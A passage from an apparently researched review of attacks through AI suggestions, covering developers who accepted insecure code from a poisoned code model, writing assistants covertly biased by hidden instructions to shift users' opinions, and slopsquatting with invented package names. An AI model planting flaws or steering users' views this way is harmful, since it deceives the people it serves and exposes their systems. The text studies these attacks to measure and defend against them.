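The SQL injection rates matter for estimating how much harm an attack would add. Without AI, 21% of the developers in the Gemini experiment left this flaw, compared with nine out of ten in the experiment by Oh and colleagues. The instruction to pay attention to security and differences in the task and participants may explain some of the gap. In the version of the formula with *u*, only a tenth of the surviving planted flaws are additional at Oh and colleagues' rate. That share rises to 79% at the Gemini experiment's rate without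 AI, and to about 90% at the 7% or 14% rate with ordinary Gemini. Nearly everyone left the cross-site request forgery flaw without any help from an attacker, so an attack would add little harm there.

### What developers ask for and what they check

Developers rarely ask an assistant for secure code, even when they know the risks. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work on a programming task with Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. The engineers chose between building a feature that updates user profiles, setting up a new project and fixing a bug in a file upload. None of the tasks mentioned security, but each had a security problem to notice or prevent.

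None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. One passage of the paper instead says that 12 of the 14 didn't mention it. Only two later found a flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the incoming request, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it listed some that the engineer hadn't considered. Neither was among the most senior people in the study, and years of experience did not reliably predict who did well.

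Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, found the same pattern in an experiment that did mention security. They studied security APIs, the ready-made functions a program uses to encrypt a connection or request access to someone's account. Each of 44 professional developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The researchers told them in advance that their code would be evaluated for security. Only seven referred to security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description.

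None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the simpler task, for example, no program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker on the network could have impersonated the server. Few developers recognised such problems. In each combination of task and condition, at most five of the 22 people said their solution was insecure.

Everyone failed on this measure, so it can't show whether Copilot made the code somewhat better or worse. The counts of individual mistakes give slightly more detail, but they were almost the same with and without Copilot. Copilot clearly helped developers get the harder program working. With it, 20 out of 22 succeeded, compared with 10 out of 22 without it. So the rate of insecure programs stayed the same while the number of working programs doubled, and only working programs are likely to be used.

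When people checked the code, they mostly checked whether it ran. One participant in the Codex experiment received a working but insecure answer to the signing task, added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the code once it passed. In the student study, 11 of the 21 participants said it was important to check an assistant's answers for function and security, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. Developers described similar habits to Lyu and colleagues.

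Bappy and colleagues also conclude that engineers trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. This is a qualitative judgement, without separate ratings for the two kinds of code, and some of their interviews complicate it. One engineer would have let AI set up a new project "without any thought" but would not have let it debug anything. The developers in the Gemini experiment rated their trust in Gemini at about 4.8 out of 7 in general and 4.1 for writing secure code. People seem to say they trust AI a little less on security. There is better evidence that they don't treat security-critical code very differently once they have it in front of them. Fourteen of the students said they distrusted AI suggestions on security, but two of them copied AI-generated code to protect the passwords.

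Interviews are more reassuring than observation. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most of the professionals mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would code written by a person. Some also thought that short snippets posed little security risk, although the insecure database query built by joining strings is only one line long. Several of the engineers who later worked with Gemini CLI compared AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but their prompts did not consistently reflect this.

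According to Bappy and colleagues, AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the user's text, which is a chance to think about injection. An assistant makes that decision first, so the programmer has to notice the problem in code that already looks finished. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the engineers would have thought about security while writing. In the password experiment, most freelancers who used no AI and had no security instruction also submitted code at first that stored passwords in plain text, so for some programmers the shift to reviewing may remove little security thinking.

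The shift helps an attacker in two ways. If the user doesn't mention security, the assistant can propose an insecure solution that still does what the user asked. Review is then the first real chance to catch the flaw, and at the company He and colleagues studied, fewer and fewer changes received any human review.

Developers could ask the assistant to do the review. Mousavi and colleagues tried this afterwards by adding a request for a security check to 38 of the recorded chats. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the program might use an outdated encryption protocol, and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It overlooked several flaws in the harder task. Two developers had asked for such a review themselves. One got a correction, and the other received useful recommendations but finished the task without acting on them.

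This remedy depends on an honest assistant. Requests to avoid the planted flaw had little effect on Tran and colleagues' poisoned model. An employer's security instructions have the same limit if developers pass them on to the assistant, but they would still help if they led developers to consult another source or run a separate scanner.

### Samples, stakes and older models

Participants had less to lose than they would at work. One student who had left out password hashing said they would have included it for a company, and an engineer who was satisfied with Gemini's output in the study said he would not have been in his job. But people may overestimate their own diligence, as the freelancers' predictions about password storage suggest. Yardim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers told some freelancers that a password storage task was real company work and told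 others that it was research, and found no difference in security. That experiment took place before AI assistants were common and covered only one task, but it is some evidence that artificial settings don't fully explain the results.

In several experiments, the researchers told participants that security mattered, which probably made them more careful than usual, since ordinary tasks seldom come with such a reminder. On the other hand, most commercial code goes through at least some later testing, and these experiments counted flaws before any of it. Their rates therefore don't measure how many flaws would remain after testing.

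Unfamiliar work may have made participants more dependent on the assistant. Thirteen of the 21 students never got their program to store a user's data, and someone who can't get a database running has little attention left for hashing. An experienced developer in a familiar project should notice more, but people also use AI for languages they don't know. One of the professionals Klemmer and colleagues interviewed could imagine asking ChatGPT for Rust code without being able to tell whether it was correct.

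The samples are more useful for identifying habits than for measuring rates. A control group of 14 is too small to estimate reliably how often people write an injectable query, and the 14 engineers recruited partly through personal contacts aren't a representative sample of the profession. Gemini CLI is also an agent that can edit files and run commands, so the study that used it is more informative about how people phrase requests than about how they accept suggestions.

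The models have changed most. Participants used Codex, the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have overtaken. Current assistants may well introduce fewer flaws on their own, although the 2026 flagship models in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests still produced them. Better models make ordinary use safer, but they also mean that more of the flaws an attacker plants would not otherwise have been there, and that developers have fewer of the bad experiences that would teach them to check.

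## An experiment with developers whose assistant had been poisoned

Oh and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of an attack through suggestions. In a laboratory study, they poisoned a model, gave it to professional developers and examined the code the developers handed in. They presented the results in May 2024, but the model, CodeGen 6.1B, dates from 2022. It was much weaker than current assistants, so the developers had more reason to check its suggestions than they would today.

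### Three groups and three tasks

Thirty developers from three software companies took part. They had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 of them worked mainly in security. Oh and colleagues divided them into three groups of ten, with four security specialists in each:

- The completion group had a tool that proposed the next piece of code, such as the settings for a function, as the developer typed.
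- The generation group had a tool that wrote a whole snippet from a description in English.
- The no-tool group had no AI assistant.

All participants could search the web. Both tools ran inside the Visual Studio Code editor and used the same model. The researchers had poisoned this model with the TrojanPuzzle method so that it suggested insecure code in response to ordinary requests for the three tasks.

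In all three tasks, the tools suggested code that worked but was insecure. For encrypting social security numbers, they suggested the weak ECB mode and a fixed, random-looking key written into the code. For the student-records task, they suggested the joined database query. The remaining task was to find the internet address of a domain name by running a system command. There, the tools suggested a setting that passes the whole command to the system's command interpreter, which lets an attacker add their own command.

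The researchers did not tell participants that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security. They asked participants to act as if they were responsible for the application, and interviewed them afterwards.

### What the developers handed in

The table lists flaws that developers took from the tool separately from those they introduced themselves. Each percentage is out of ten people, except in the no-tool group's encryption task, where it is out of nine because one person failed the task.

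| Flaw | Generation: from the tool | Generation: own | Completion: from the tool | Completion: own | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 44.4% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

In total, 90% of the generation group and 80% of the completion group left their code open to SQL injection, so neither tool made people do worse than the no-tool group on that task. In the slides for their conference talk, *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore limit one of their claims, that developers with AI tools wrote more insecure code, to the encryption and domain-name tasks.

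Seven of the ten people in the generation group submitted code containing all four planted flaws. They typically typed a short request, skimmed the code and handed it in once the output looked right. Four of the ten were not confident they understood their own code. All ten still rated the domain-name task "very easy".

The no-tool group did well on encryption and command injection largely because good examples were easy to find. For encryption, four developers used the same web page, where the sample code had a random key and a secure mode. In the domain-name task, eight people called a standard function and kept its default setting, which is safe. Neither approach required much knowledge of security. The database task had no such safeguard, and nine out of ten developers built the query by joining strings, which is insecure. The developer credited with the secure query said it became secure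 by accident, after several changes to fix errors.

### Applying the formula

The formula for added harm, *m* × *a* × (*s* − *b*), can be applied to these results. In the generation group, *m* (the chance that the assistant shows the manipulated suggestion) can be set to 1, since nearly everyone asked the tool for code. Survival, *s*, is also 1 because nobody reviewed the programs before the researchers counted the flaws. Conditional acceptance, *a*, is the share of developers whose final code contained the tool's flaw, and the baseline, *b*, comes from the no-tool group.

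For the encryption mode, the formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.111) = 0.71, or 71 added flaws per 100 developers. The observed difference between the groups was 80% − 11.1%, or about 69 percentage points.

| Flaw | *a* | *b* | Predicted increase | Observed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 0.8 | 0.111 | 71 points | 69 points |
| Fixed encryption key | 0.9 | 0.444 | 50 points | 56 points |
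| SQL injection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 points | 0 points |
| Command injection | 0.7 | 0.2 | 56 points | 50 points |

Developers accepted the insecure query slightly more often than the weak encryption mode, but the attack did not raise the rate of SQL injection, because most of them would have built the query by joining strings anyway. An attacker gains far more by replacing a safe default or a good example from the documentation, because most of the accepted flaws are then ones the developers would not have introduced themselves.

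The close match is weaker support for the formula than it seems. Because *a* comes from the same group as the observed rate, the comparison tests only the assumption that people who don't take the tool's flaw produce flawed results at the baseline rate. There were seven such cases across the four flaws. The formula predicts about two flawed results among them, and there was one. In the database task, one person avoided the planted flaw and wrote a secure query, which accounts for the whole gap between 9 points and 0.

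The developers can also be compared with the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who gave up a correct answer in 35% of cases after seeing a wrong one. The no-tool group suggests that about 89% of developers would have chosen a secure encryption mode unaided. Assuming the tool made nobody safer, about 78% of those developers in the generation group and about 21% in the completion group ended up with the weak mode. So 35% looks too low an estimate for people who ask an assistant for a whole snippet and too high for people who get small completions. Unlike the physicians, the generation group had no earlier answer of their own to defend.

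The design has a serious gap because no group used an unpoisoned version of the same tool. CodeGen might have suggested a fixed key or a joined query even without poisoning, which would make *b* for an attack on existing users higher than in the no-tool group. *b* could also be lower, because an unpoisoned assistant might suggest the safe query to people who would otherwise have joined the strings. With a lower *b*, planting the flaw would add more than the zero in the table.

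### What ten people per group can show

Fisher's exact test measures how likely chance alone is to produce a difference this large. Nineteen developers finished the encryption task with either the generation tool or no tool, and nine of them used the weak mode. If the tool made no difference, those nine would be a random selection from the 19. There are 92,378 ways to choose nine people from 19, and only 506 of them produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one (eight with the tool and one without). The probability is 506 / 92,378, or about 0.005.

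Chance is a poor explanation for that difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. With eight acceptances out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. For the weak mode, the same test comparing the generation group with the completion group (eight against three) gives a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not firm evidence of a difference.

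The probability for command injection is also 0.07, with seven flawed programs in the generation group and two in the no-tool group. That result depends on how one participant's program is classified. Oh and colleagues counted it as secure because it filtered special characters out of the domain name. But the code they print blocks only two characters and still uses the dangerous setting, so an attacker could use other characters to add a command. If this program counts as vulnerable, the comparison becomes eight against two and the probability drops to 0.02.

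Oh and colleagues report a much stronger statistical result for the contrast between the tools (p < 0.0005). Their figure corresponds to pooling all four flaws, which gives 33 out of 40 for the generation tool and 13 out of 40 for the completion tool. Pooling treats each person's four results as independent, although someone who pastes code without reading it will probably do so every time. Counting people instead avoids this problem. Seven people in the generation group and none in the completion group accepted all four flaws (p ≈ 0.003 by the exact test). This comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that the contrast between the tools is real.

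### Why completion did less damage

The laboratory result was the opposite of what people's stated trust would suggest. Before the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people. About nine in ten were students, though most had earned money from programming at some point. About half (50.8%) said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12.2% for generation tools.

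Timing seems to be the main reason for the reversal. A completion tool can suggest little until the developer has written something, so most of the completion group began by searching the web. The generation group mostly began by asking the tool, and its insecure code became their first draft.

Using code from web pages gave developers in the completion group further protection. Five of them copied and pasted it, which did not activate the tool, so the manipulated suggestion often never appeared. This reduces *m* in the formula. Three others read code on a web page and typed it in themselves. The tool could still show its own suggestion as they typed, but they already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored it, which reduces *a*. The experiment gives only the product of *m* and *a*, about 0.3 for the encryption mode, so it can't show which effect was larger.

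The protection was incomplete, as three of the five who pasted code still took at least one planted flaw. One of them, a security specialist, had chosen a secure encryption mode and then ran into an unrelated error. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested the insecure ECB mode, and he accepted. He also took the fixed key after an error about key length, because he expected the tool to supply "a key of the perfect length". Next edit suggestions could be similarly risky because they appear while developers are changing code they have already written.

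The survey answers may also refer to a different kind of suggestion. Of the respondents who used completion tools, 81% often used IntelliSense in Visual Studio Code, which is best known for listing the functions and settings available at the cursor. Some respondents trusted completions because they believed the suggestions came from official documentation, but trusting a tool to complete a function's name is quite different from trusting it to choose an encryption mode.

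This makes it risky to conclude that completion is safe today. Oh and colleagues classified GitHub Copilot as a generation tool, although much of its output appears as grey text at the cursor. Current inline completion can also write a whole function. Developers have also become less likely to start with a web search. Yardim and colleagues found that many participants turned to AI for password storage without being told to. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 14 of 20 developers used Copilot's in-code suggestions more than its chat during the observed sessions. They preferred in-code suggestions for simple changes and chat for debugging. Whether the developer already has code from another source when the suggestion arrives probably matters more than the type of tool.

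### Security specialists and awareness of poisoning

Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure key. In the completion group, three of the four specialists accepted the weak encryption mode, while all six other developers chose a secure one. Those six did so because they had followed secure examples from the web, mainly to get their programs working, and not because they knew more about encryption.

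In the generation group, the specialists' code contained 11 of 16 possible planted flaws, and the other developers' code contained 22 of 24. The specialist who wrote the secure database query also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors and used the tool's fixed key when time ran short. Another specialist rejected the tool's code in two tasks because he doubted it would work, not because he thought it was insecure.

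Most specialists recognised the security issues when the researchers raised them in the interviews, and some had already guessed that security was involved. They said they had focused on getting the program to work because time was limited. Many also knew little about cryptography, which is a specialism of its own. The comparison between specialists and non-specialists is weak because the developers counted as non-specialists mostly built tools for analysing compiled programs, which has some connection to security. Oh and colleagues found no significant relationship between years of programming and resistance to the attack, but experience did help in the larger study by Jost and colleagues.

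The survey suggests that lack of knowledge explains part of the acceptance. Although 81.5% of respondents reported some security experience, only 18.5% could find the flaw in a short piece of encryption code when asked to look for one, and 8.4% found both that flaw and one in the handling of a key. Someone who can't spot a flaw when told it is there is unlikely to notice it in a suggestion. Only three respondents gave security as a reason for distrusting AI tools, and most complaints were about code that didn't work.

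Of the people who answered a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. Oh and colleagues do not report how many answered, and those who did may differ from the rest.

The laboratory setting probably raised acceptance. Participants received $12 for Python tasks unrelated to their jobs, and many worked mainly in C or C++. All came from companies the researchers had worked with or had personal connections to. Oh and colleagues balanced the groups by company and security background but do not mention random assignment. On the other hand, a developer with a real deadline may be just as rushed, and the web pages and defaults that protected the no-tool group are also available at work.

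### Later experiments

Several later experiments have given people manipulated suggestions, although none repeats the comparison between completion and generation. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It has several authors in common with the original study and used the same model and poisoning method. In the experiment, 61 undergraduates with security training could use a poisoned plug-in for an encryption task and a system-command task. More than 95% accepted the insecure suggestion, although about half had said in a survey that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code. This agrees with the high acceptance in the original generation group. However, the experiment doesn't show how many flaws the poisoning added, because it had no group of students working unaided.

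Yan and colleagues tested whether people would accept flaws that an attacker had disguised to get past scanners. Ten participants wrote one program with a poisoned model and another with a clean one. Nine accepted at least one of the two planted flaws without changing it. The tenth was dissatisfied with how the code worked and edited it slightly, but left the flaws in, so the disguise evidently did not deter people. By the researchers' count, eight of the ten accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's. This fits the expectation that people accept manipulated suggestions about as often as honest ones, but the two models handled different tasks, and ten people are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

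Attackers can get such results without poisoning. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave freelancers a manipulated chat assistant, mainly to test warnings and other interventions. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, left the model behind ChatGPT untouched and tampered with what reached the user, through either the user's account settings or a browser extension. Their 21 participants had experience in both programming and cybersecurity. Seven of the eight in the account version and ten of the 13 in the extension version did not notice the planted flaws.

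These figures can't serve directly as *a*, because someone who misses a flaw may not put it into a finished program. But they show that people with relevant training often miss planted flaws in the output of a much newer assistant than CodeGen. Even after taking part, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered the risk of such an attack.

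## Experiments with biased writing assistants

An attacker who can bias a drafting tool could spread an argument through emails, reviews and online comments written by real people. Researchers have studied this by building writing assistants that favour one side of a question. They measured what people wrote with these assistants and what they said they believed afterwards.

### Writing about social media

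In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word with the Tab key. About half of these people got suggestions in favor of the view that social media is good for society, and the other half got suggestions in favor of the view that it is bad.

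The researchers biased the model without retraining it, by having their server add hidden instructions to each request sent to the model. At first, the model tended to go along with participants who argued strongly for the opposing view, so the researchers added an instruction to keep supporting the intended one. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view. A tool's operator, or whoever controls its browser extension, could add hidden instructions in the same way.

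The raters also labelled the sentences in the finished posts. People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant made people 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical one made them 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% and the share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%, which are large increases but less than a doubling.

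Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. About one in four accepted no suggestions. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, so haste seems to explain only part of it.

The assistants changed people's opinions less than they changed the writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, while the opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5. Some people evidently wrote things that they did not believe a few minutes later, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants the comments to appear.

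The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, and neither did the study of poisoned code assistants by Oh and colleagues. This matters less in this experiment because the two assistants had opposite biases. If writing with AI simply made people more positive or more negative, it could not have moved the groups in opposite directions.

### Two larger experiments on public policy

Few people have fixed views about social media. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) turned to more divisive questions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

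*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group had an assistant that used GPT-3.5 to suggest phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither. Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

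People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't account for all of its influence. However, people read the list once, before they began writing, while the assistant kept offering arguments as they wrote. Repetition and timing could explain some of the difference.

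The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who did not accept any suggested words. These users may have differed from the others from the start. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing would have been less favourable to testing than average, which makes it harder to attribute their shift towards the assistant's view to their existing opinions.

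This result weakens the case for using acceptance rates to measure influence. For opinions, the formula underestimates added harm because it counts a rejected suggestion as having no effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had surveyed participants weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People who used the assistant shifted towards its position, but the control group did not. This is stronger evidence than a survey taken only afterwards, because it doesn't depend on the groups having started with the same views.

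### Who noticed, and whether warnings helped

Few participants noticed the assistants' bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants with AI support in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the social media experiment, only 10% of the people who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

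In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected that pointing out the bias would help. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

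Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Warning them about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up. These participants could compare each recommendation with the sample itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In a conversation, people can at least tell which arguments come from the chatbot.

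A writing assistant offers neither advantage. Writers who are warned that it leans to one side still don't know what they would have written without it, so they can't correct for its influence. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside each biased suggestion to work, but the experiments did not test this.

### How rejected suggestions can still influence people

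In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how these shifts happen. They gave the social media task to 19 people, then played back each session and asked what the person had been thinking at each step. They also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 participants from the original experiment. These logs can help explain the original result, but they don't confirm it independently.

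The interviews suggest that the process begins when a writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears, and the writer's attention shifts to reading it. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The logs fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because reading and judging suggestions used up much of the time they saved on typing.

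Once a suggestion appears, writers decide whether they agree with it, which is easier than working out what they think. Many accept suggestions readily. One participant, who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, accepted several criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Two others said they read suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then began to accept them without reading to the end. An attacker could exploit this by biasing only the later suggestions.

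After accepting a suggestion, people often shortened it, changed a few words or added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept its main idea. They felt in control throughout because they could delete or change anything, even though they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered. The assistant could steer them towards a conclusion using only true statements, by repeatedly bringing up addiction and bullying and never mentioning friendship.

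In the logs, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it. Across all topics, the odds that a participant wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction.

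In an earlier study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) watched 14 amateur writers in India think aloud as they wrote film reviews. Each wrote one review alone and one with an assistant trained on either favourable or unfavourable reviews. One writer rejected a suggestion that praised the script but still took up its topic, writing that "the writing of the film was weird". Another accepted a sentence about the acting because it was "good enough to go with", although they had planned to discuss the acting later.

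The researchers suspect that judging so many suggestions tires people and makes them less critical, an effect they call evaluator fatigue, but they did not measure it. They observed that writers who already had an idea in mind were harder to influence. These writers sometimes swapped their wording for the assistant's, but none dropped an idea of their own for one it suggested. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, a practice this observation supports.

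How far the suggestions were from the writer's own view also seemed to matter. When they were only somewhat more negative or positive, some writers' opinions shifted towards them. One writer had thought a film mediocre but was convinced it was bad by the end of the review, partly because they mistakenly believed the suggestions reflected opinion on the internet. When the suggestions opposed the writer's view, writers mostly dismissed them, and one responded with a harsher sentence than they might otherwise have written. A small bias may therefore be more effective than a large one. This is only a hypothesis, since the study had 14 writers and the strongly biased assistant in the social media experiment did change people's writing on average.

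These experiments don't show why people's opinions change after they stop writing. Williams-Ceci described three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from their own text. Or the assistant's arguments may still be fresh in their memory when they answer the survey. If memory is the main reason, the shift would probably fade sooner, and an attacker would gain less from it.

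### Sentiment, stereotypes and style

Suggestions can also change a text without containing an argument. In an experiment by Arnold and colleagues, cited in Bhat and colleagues' film study, people wrote more positive reviews when the predictive text leaned positive. Single-word suggestions can also have an effect. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to continue seven short stories, most of them with a tool that offered up to three possible next words, as a phone keyboard does. The suggestions either followed gender stereotypes, such as "he" for a president, or went against them.

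The table shows how many characters of the stereotypical gender people wrote for each character of the other gender.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Person marrying Joe | 12.00 | 11.17 | 3.00 |
| Person marrying Sherry | 5.67 | 8.25 | 1.44 |

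Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference. This was true even for the president, where the ratio looks much higher but is based on very few female characters. Most people wrote stereotypical characters even without such suggestions, just as most developers in the experiment by Oh and colleagues wrote the insecure database query unaided.

Counter-stereotypical suggestions changed the stories, although writers overrode them much more often than stereotypical ones. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because people most readily accept suggestions that match what they would have written, and those suggestions change the story least. Even when every relevant suggestion went against the stereotype, stereotypical characters remained more common in all five cases. Longer suggestions might steer writers more, since Baumler and Daumé cite research by Dhillon and colleagues in which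 paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions particularly strongly.

A tool can have such effects even if nobody deliberately biased it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They chose more Western foods and described their own festivals more as an outsider might. The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, but the result suggests that an attacker's bias would add to one the tool already has. A user who notices a slant could easily attribute it to the model rather than to an attacker.

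Users' satisfaction may not reveal the problem either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. If people are content with text that doesn't sound like them, they have little reason to look for a planted argument in it.

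### How a biased sentence differs from insecure code

Testing with hostile input can reveal the flaw in the joined database query, but no such test exists for a sentence like "standardised testing gives every student a fair chance". A reasonable person could hold that opinion, and the writer may have held it already. An investigator would have to collect suggestions from many sessions, not just one essay, to find out whether the tool favours one side.

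Review also protects less against biased opinions than against insecure code, because the main check on an opinion piece is usually the writer's own judgement of whether it says what they think. If the assistant has changed what they think, the text will pass that check. The personal examples that people add make the argument look even more like their own. If a colleague questions it, the writer will probably defend it, whereas a developer who learns that a query is insecure will usually fix it.

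A single slanted comment does very little harm, whereas one insecure query can expose a company's entire database, so an attacker would need to shift many users slightly. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. As a rough illustration, if a biased assistant changed the answers of one user in ten, similar to the ten-point difference in the social media survey, it would have to reach 200,000 people in the state while they were writing about a relevant subject. The change would also have to last until they voted and affect their vote. A popular email service could reach that many people, but doing so with a malicious browser extension would be much harder.

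For this reason, the operator of a widely used tool is a more plausible source of mass influence than an outside intruder. An intruder might do better with a narrower aim, such as improving the reviews of one product or putting a favourable sentence into one organisation's reports. The film study suggests that biased suggestions can affect reviews, though its participants did not have to answer to readers for what they wrote.

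### What real users might do differently

All of these experiments used artificial writing tasks, and most recruited paid participants online. In the social media experiment, people spent about six minutes on the whole task and earned $1.50. They had little reason to care whether the post represented them well. Someone writing to their manager or publishing under their own name would probably read suggestions more carefully. People with settled views might also be harder to influence, although the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts on contested questions such as the death penalty.

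The researchers also made the bias strong and kept it in place for the whole session, so the chance of seeing a manipulated suggestion, *m*, was close to 1 for anyone who paused while writing. This was a sensible way to test whether an effect exists, but a real attacker might have to be more restrained, since any user who notices the slant could report it. A tool that slanted one suggestion in fifty would presumably have a much smaller effect per session, but the experiments don't show how much smaller.

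Participants used the assistant for a few minutes and answered the survey soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether their opinions had returned to normal a week later. People who use a drafting tool at work may see its suggestions every day for years. Over that time, the effects could accumulate, or users could learn to ignore the tool, as some of the film reviewers did within a single session.

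## Reported attacks: invented packages, pasted commands and planted recommendations

The clearest real-world attack through an AI suggestion took place in December 2025, when a Mac user installed malware by pasting a command from what looked like helpful ChatGPT advice. Most other reports describe either a researcher's demonstration or an exposure, meaning that an attacker could have exploited a suggestion, or tried to, but nobody has shown that a person acted on it.

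### Packages that don't exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model names the packages its code needs, it sometimes invents one. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and runs the install command downloads the attacker's code. This attack is usually called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025.

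The model suggests the invented package by mistake, without any influence from the attacker. The install command fails with an error until the attacker registers the name. It then succeeds, which a developer could easily take as confirmation that the package is genuine. Installation can also run the package's code before any test or review, so survival, *s*, is effectively 1.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and compared the recommended packages with lists of real ones. Invented names made up 5.2% of recommendations from commercial models and 21.7% from open ones, with 205,474 different invented names in total.

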